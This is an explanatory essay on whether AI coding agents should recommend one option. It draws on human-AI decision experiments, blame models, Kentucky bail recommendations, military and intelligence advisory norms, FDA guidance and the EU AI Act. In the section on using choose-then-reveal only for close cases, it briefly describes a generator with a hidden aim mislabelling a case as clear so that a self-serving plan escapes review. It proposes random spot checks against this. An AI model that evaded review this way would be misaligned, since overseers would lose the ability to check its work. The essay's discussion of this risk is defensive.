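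The August 2026 version of the paper uses the same curve to predict results with GPT-5.6 Sol, which was right 86.4% of the time with web access. The best arrangement would leave 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but would be only 0.4 points more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. Showing people the AI's assessments and letting them make every decision would lower accuracy to 83.0%. These predictions assume that people would respond to the newer model's stated probabilities exactly as they did to GPT-4o's.

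Applying the method to database plans would be hard. With three plans, *V* depends on three probabilities instead of one, and the researchers used about 45,000 judgments to estimate even the simpler curve. A company with a few dozen past migrations could only compare rough categories, such as clear and close cases. The three-level display in the table did as well as exact figures, so a rough version might work almost as well.

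### An adviser that sometimes gives no advice

Withholding some rankings may also change how people treat the ones they see. Wolczynski and colleagues tested this in their finance experiment, in which 455 people made eight decisions each. One group got advice every time. The other group saw "No advice available" on two decisions chosen at random from the middle of the session. On the last two decisions, everyone got advice to switch to a good option they hadn't picked.

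| Participants | Took the advice after constant advice | Took the advice after some gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The gaps affected experts and non-experts differently. That difference was statistically significant, although the fall among non-experts could be chance. Among experts whose own answers were wrong, acceptance fell from 57% to 41% over time when the advice was constant, but rose from 61% to 67% when there were gaps. The gaps therefore seem to have kept experts from tiring of the advice. Experts also reported less mental effort with gaps, but the researchers attribute only about 2 of the 15 points to that.

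The experiment can't show whether withholding bad advice improves decisions, because the AI's advice was always sound and was withheld at random. The comparison may also make withholding advice look better than it is, because when one group got no advice, the other was sometimes advised to swap one good option for another. Wolczynski and colleagues found no sign that these extra disagreements put experts off, but only 115 participants counted as experts.

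A real system can withhold its ranking when its confidence is low, or when people like the user have usually done better on similar cases. It can't withhold the ranking exactly when the ranking is wrong, because a system that could detect its errors would rank the plans differently. A programmer who knows when the system withholds its ranking will read "No advice available" as a useful warning that the plans are hard to tell apart, and the message doesn't point her to any of them.

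### Using the procedure only for close cases

Using choose-then-reveal only in some cases could greatly reduce its burden. Suppose, as before, that clear and close cases are equally common, and that the generator is right in 95% of clear cases and 65% of close ones. Suppose also that the generator can tell them apart, and that the programmer and the reviewer each do equally well on both kinds.

In clear cases, the programmer disagrees with the generator 42% of the time, and the generator is right in about 90% of those disagreements, so a reviewer who is right 90% of the time does no better than the generator. In close cases, the programmer and generator disagree 54% of the time, and the generator is right in only 48% of those disagreements, so the same reviewer helps a great deal. The company could mark the preferred plan in clear cases and, in close ones, show the ranking only after the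 programmer has chosen.

| Arrangement | Reviews per 100 choices | Programmer's reading time | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the mark in every case | 0 | None | 80% |
| Choose-then-reveal in every case | 48 | 300 hours | 91% |
| Mark in clear cases, choose-then-reveal in close ones | 27 | 150 hours | 91% |

The combination is as accurate as the full procedure and needs little more than half the reviews and half the reading. But it depends on the generator's own confidence, and current models are often confident about work that fails. If the generator labeled every case clear, nobody would check anything and accuracy would fall back to 80%. A generator with a hidden aim could deliberately label a case clear so that nobody checked the one plan that served that aim.

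Spot checks would offer some protection. The software could run the full procedure on a random tenth of the clear cases, which would add about two reviews per hundred choices. A wrong plan that the generator had labelled clear would then have about an 8% chance of reaching the reviewer. That is enough to reveal a generator that is regularly overconfident, but a company would need a much higher rate of checks for changes it couldn't undo.

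## How a recommendation shifts responsibility

A programmer can be convinced that plan B is better and still choose plan A because it is marked, since the mark gives her an excuse if the plan fails. The mark can influence her choice in this way even if it doesn't change what she believes about the plans.

An ideal reasoner cares only about which plan works, so she doesn't need the excuse that a recommendation provides. The proof that free information can't harm her therefore doesn't apply to someone who has to answer to a manager.

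### A model of the extra cost

In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) use a mathematical model in which a person chooses between a safe action and a risky one. She suffers an extra personal loss if she goes against the recommendation and turns out to be wrong.

Suppose the programmer can run a database migration tonight or rehearse it on a copy first. Rehearsing a migration that would have worked wastes *c*₁ days, and running one that fails costs *c*₂ days. She should run it if the probability of failure is no higher than

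*p* = *c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂).

Now suppose the coding agent recommends rehearsing. If she runs the migration anyway and it fails, she also takes the blame, which is as bad for her as losing another *Δ* days. Her limit falls to

*p* = *c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + *Δ*).

If an unnecessary rehearsal wastes 2 days and a failure wastes 8, she should accept a risk of up to 20%. If she counts the blame for a failure as another 10 days lost, she accepts only 10%. Suppose she has taken the agent's warning into account and still puts the risk at 15%. The company would lose 1.2 days on average if she ran the migration (0.15 × 8) and 1.7 if she rehearsed (0.85 × 2), so she should run it. But with the blame included, she expects to lose 2.7 days by running it (0.15 × 18), so she rehearses. Her choice loses the company half a day on average, and the log shows one more case in which she agreed with the agent.

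People are often blamed more for one kind of mistake than another. As McLaughlin and Spiess point out, a doctor who orders an unnecessary test may annoy an insurer, but one who skips a recommended test and misses a disease may face a lawsuit. The extra loss can also arise without a manager or a court, because people tend to feel losses more strongly than gains and can come to measure losses against the recommendation. If losses weigh twice as much as gains, *Δ* in the model equals the loss from the mistake, which is 8 days here. That lowers the programmer's limit to about 11%.

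McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a larger extra penalty never improves decisions and can make them worse, if the person and the designer otherwise agree on how bad each mistake is. If they disagree, the pressure may help. Fear of blame might lead a programmer who cares too little about lost data to rehearse about as often as she should.

A recommendation can be worse than none. Suppose the programmer knows that on her unusual database the agent's marks are right only 40% of the time. When she and the agent disagree, her plan is best 56% of the time and the marked plan 25%, so she should keep her own. But if being blamed for overriding the mark makes a mistake more than about 71% worse for her, it is in her interest to follow the mark. She is then right 40% of the time, instead of the 60% she would manage with her own plans.

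### When the agent should say nothing

The designer can reduce this damage by withholding some recommendations. In an example that McLaughlin and Spiess use, the human and the algorithm each see half of the evidence. For the migration, imagine that each half gives a danger score that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and that the migration fails if the two scores add up to 1 or more. The programmer sees her own score and the agent's recommendation, but not the agent's score. If both kinds of mistake are equally costly, the set-up gives these error rates:

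| What the agent shows | Wrong choices if she doesn't fear blame | Wrong choices if she never defies advice to rehearse |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% | 25% |
| "Run" or "rehearse" in every case | 12.5% | 18.8% |
| The same, but nothing in the middle third of cases | 8.3% | 11.1% |

If the agent makes no recommendation when its score falls in the middle third, even a programmer who doesn't fear blame benefits, because she learns that the score is borderline. A programmer who fears blame benefits more, because she is also free to use what she knows. If the agent had to recommend something every time, it could still reduce her errors to 16.7% by advising a rehearsal only for the top third of its scores instead of the top half.

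If the screen already shows the agent's estimate of the risk, an explicit recommendation adds no information, and McLaughlin and Spiess conclude from the model that it can only distort the decision. The estimate can create some of the same pressure, because people may read a high risk as advice to play safe.

Withholding a recommendation lowers accuracy when the human is the weaker judge. In the running example, the generator is right in 95% of clear cases and 65% of close ones, and the programmer is right in 60% of both. If she follows every mark, she is right 80% of the time. If the generator marks an option only in clear cases, she is right 77.5% of the time. Withholding a recommendation helps only where her own judgment, once she is free to use it, is better than the generator's, and where nobody blames her for a failure when the generator marked no option.

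### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

Researchers can rarely tell whether people follow a recommendation because it informs them or because it protects them from blame, since software usually provides both at once. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) examines a case in which people had the information before they had the protection.

Judges in Kentucky set bail by phone, usually within minutes of hearing about a case from a court officer. The officer could tell the judge whether a points checklist rated the defendant's risk of missing court or being rearrested as low, moderate or high. In June 2011 a new law added a recommendation that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. The checklist didn't change, and a judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

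The recommendation appears to have done more than inform judges, since they already knew the risk level. In about 131,000 cases between March 2011 and June 2013, release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%, for low- and moderate-risk cases. High-risk cases, which had no recommendation, showed no similar rise.

The comparison has a flaw, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some may have been seeing it for the first time. Albright estimated that judges had already used it in about 80% of cases, and then looked at defendants just below the cut-off for high risk. After she allowed for the new information, the recommendation still raised their chance of release without money bail by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points from a base of about 16%, an increase of 30% to 40%. She also examined people arrested for minor offences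 who had no risk factors, for whom a "low risk" rating would have told judges little new. Their rate of release without money bail also rose, by about 15 points from 66%.

Albright thinks the recommendation reduced the consequences judges faced for mistakes, because a judge could blame the legislature if a released defendant committed a crime. In McLaughlin and Spiess's slightly different model, going against advice makes the consequences of a mistake worse for the decision-maker. In both accounts, the recommended choice is safer for the person making it.

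The data fit that explanation but don't prove it. Judges may also have read the recommendation as a statement of what lawmakers wanted, or accepted it to save effort on a short call. The data cover only a few months before the change. A state legislature also has authority that a coding agent lacks, so a label on a database plan would probably have a smaller effect.

Another study of bail judges suggests more directly that blame matters. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and the rate of pretrial misconduct barely changed. Since an approaching election makes mistakes more embarrassing without making the algorithm more accurate, fear of blame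 could explain the change, although some judges may just have wanted to look tough.

Kentucky also shows how much policy a recommendation can contain. The checklist ranked defendants by risk, but it couldn't determine how many should go free. Lawmakers set the cutoff for release at 14 points out of 24, which covered 90% of cases, although judges had been releasing only 32% without money bail. A cutoff of 4 points would have matched what judges were already doing. A coding agent makes a similar choice, usually without a vote, when it turns estimates of cost and risk into one recommended plan.

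### What human advisers may recommend

Long before AI systems wrote plans, armies, intelligence agencies and scientific advisers had to decide whether an adviser should name a preferred option, and they reached different answers.

In the process described in the US Army's manual *Planning and Orders Production* (2022), the staff works out several courses of action, tests each in a war game, compares them against set criteria and recommends one. The commander can accept the recommendation, change it or reject all the options. Getting a recommendation saves time for the commander, who has the least to spare. The commander also gives guidance before the staff writes any plans, so the recommendation should already reflect the commander's priorities.

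Army regulations hold commanders responsible for everything their units do or fail to do, so "my staff advised it" is a poor defence. This pushes *Δ* towards zero, because the consequences of a failure for the commander are about the same whether or not the staff supported the plan. A company could achieve a similar effect by judging the programmer on how well she reasoned, whichever plan she chose. Managers may find that hard to do after a failure, when the recommendation she ignored looks obviously right.

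In the American military tradition of *completed staff work*, officers are expected to bring the chief a finished proposal and to ask themselves whether they would stake their professional reputation on it. That personal stake is harder to create for a coding agent, which has no career to lose. Its past performance can still count against it, but only if someone records it.

Intelligence analysts work under nearly the opposite rule. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the US Director of National Intelligence, forbids them from shaping assessments to advocate a policy. An analyst who wants a war has a reason to exaggerate the threat, so officials who oppose the war have a reason to distrust the assessment. Analysts can still describe what each option would probably lead to.

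The worry about slanted facts applies well to coding agents, because the same agent often writes both the plan descriptions and the label marking the preferred one. But deleting the label would copy only part of the intelligence rule, which separates the people who describe the world from the people who argue for a policy. Under that rule, someone still argues for a policy. A plan generator that only describes its plans, with a separate evaluator to recommend one, is closer to that rule.

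In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke distinguishes two roles for scientists. An *issue advocate* narrows the choice, typically to a single option, while an *honest broker* widens it, or at least makes it clearer, so that decision-makers can narrow it according to their own values. Pielke doesn't object to open advocacy, but he does object to experts who push a policy while claiming only to report the science, because they erode people's trust in experts.

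Pielke also explains when widening the choice is useful. If a tornado is approaching, everyone wants to survive, and good information about its path more or less settles what to do. In a dispute like the one over abortion, people want different things, and no amount of evidence will settle it. A programmer choosing between a quick repair and a durable one may be in either position. If she has told the agent that the company will replace the system next year, her goal is clear, and a recommendation is like a tornado warning. If she hasn't decided what matters, she needs a broker to widen her options. Pielke doubts that one expert can usually do that job, since a fair range of options tends to need people with different views. The same doubt applies to a single generator that writes all the options.

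### What the FDA allows

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had to distinguish software that helps a doctor decide from software that decides for her. A 2016 law exempts some software for health professionals from regulation as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out the four conditions for this exemption, two of which bear on marking a preferred option. The software must support or provide recommendations, and it must let the professional independently review the basis for them, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software. The guidance gives the agency's current view and isn't legally binding.

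The agency published this version on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, explains how this version treats different outputs. The table assumes that the software meets the other conditions.

| What the software gives the professional | How the FDA treats it |
|---|---|
| A list of options | Not a medical device |
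| A list in order of priority | Not a medical device |
| One option, when others are also clinically appropriate | A medical device, which the FDA oversees |
| One option, when only that one is clinically appropriate | A device, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the rules |

A ranked list therefore gets the same treatment as an unranked one. The FDA is concerned about software that gives the doctor only one option, which is the strongest form of marking. The fourth row is new. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, critics said the earlier insistence on several options made developers add artificial choices even where medical guidelines pointed to a single best treatment. Padding a list that way would not protect anyone's judgment, and it might add a decoy that makes the favoured option look better.

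The exception moves the difficult decision to an earlier stage. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out that the agency doesn't define "clinically appropriate". A developer must therefore judge that no other option should be shown, and the doctor may never see the options the developer ruled out.

Whether the exception applies also depends on urgency. Faruq and Deoras say that software recommending one type of care for chronic back pain can qualify, but the same software for back pain after an accident can't, because the professional may not have time to check the advice. They also want the software to explain in plain language how it works, what data it's based on and what patient information it lacks, with the most relevant facts first. A five-word label and a one-sentence description are probably too short to explain all this for a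 database plan. The FDA doesn't regulate databases, but we can test a database recommendation the same way, by asking whether the programmer could check the reasons for it in the time she has.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act focuses more on human oversight than on how many options a person sees. Article 14 covers oversight of high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many used in hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. A tool that plans changes to a shop's database would normally fall outside that category.

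According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply high-risk AI systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to "remain aware" that they may rely on the output automatically or too much. This applies particularly to systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions. Overseers must also be able to disregard or override the output. The article does not ban marking a preferred option or require a list of alternatives.

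An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties. The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, 2026) gives both new dates.

*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act puts its duties mainly on the companies that provide AI systems and doesn't deal adequately with design and context as causes of over-reliance. It also argues that a duty to make people aware of something is difficult to enforce. A warning in a manual might make a programmer more aware, but her screen would still show the agent's preferred option already selected.

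Awareness also does little to reduce fear of blame. The programmer who put the risk at 15% and rehearsed anyway had weighed the agent's advice correctly, without relying on it too much, but she was unwilling to take the blame alone if she was wrong. The right to override the agent does little for her unless her employer also blames her no more for a reasonable override that fails than for a reasonable agreement that fails.
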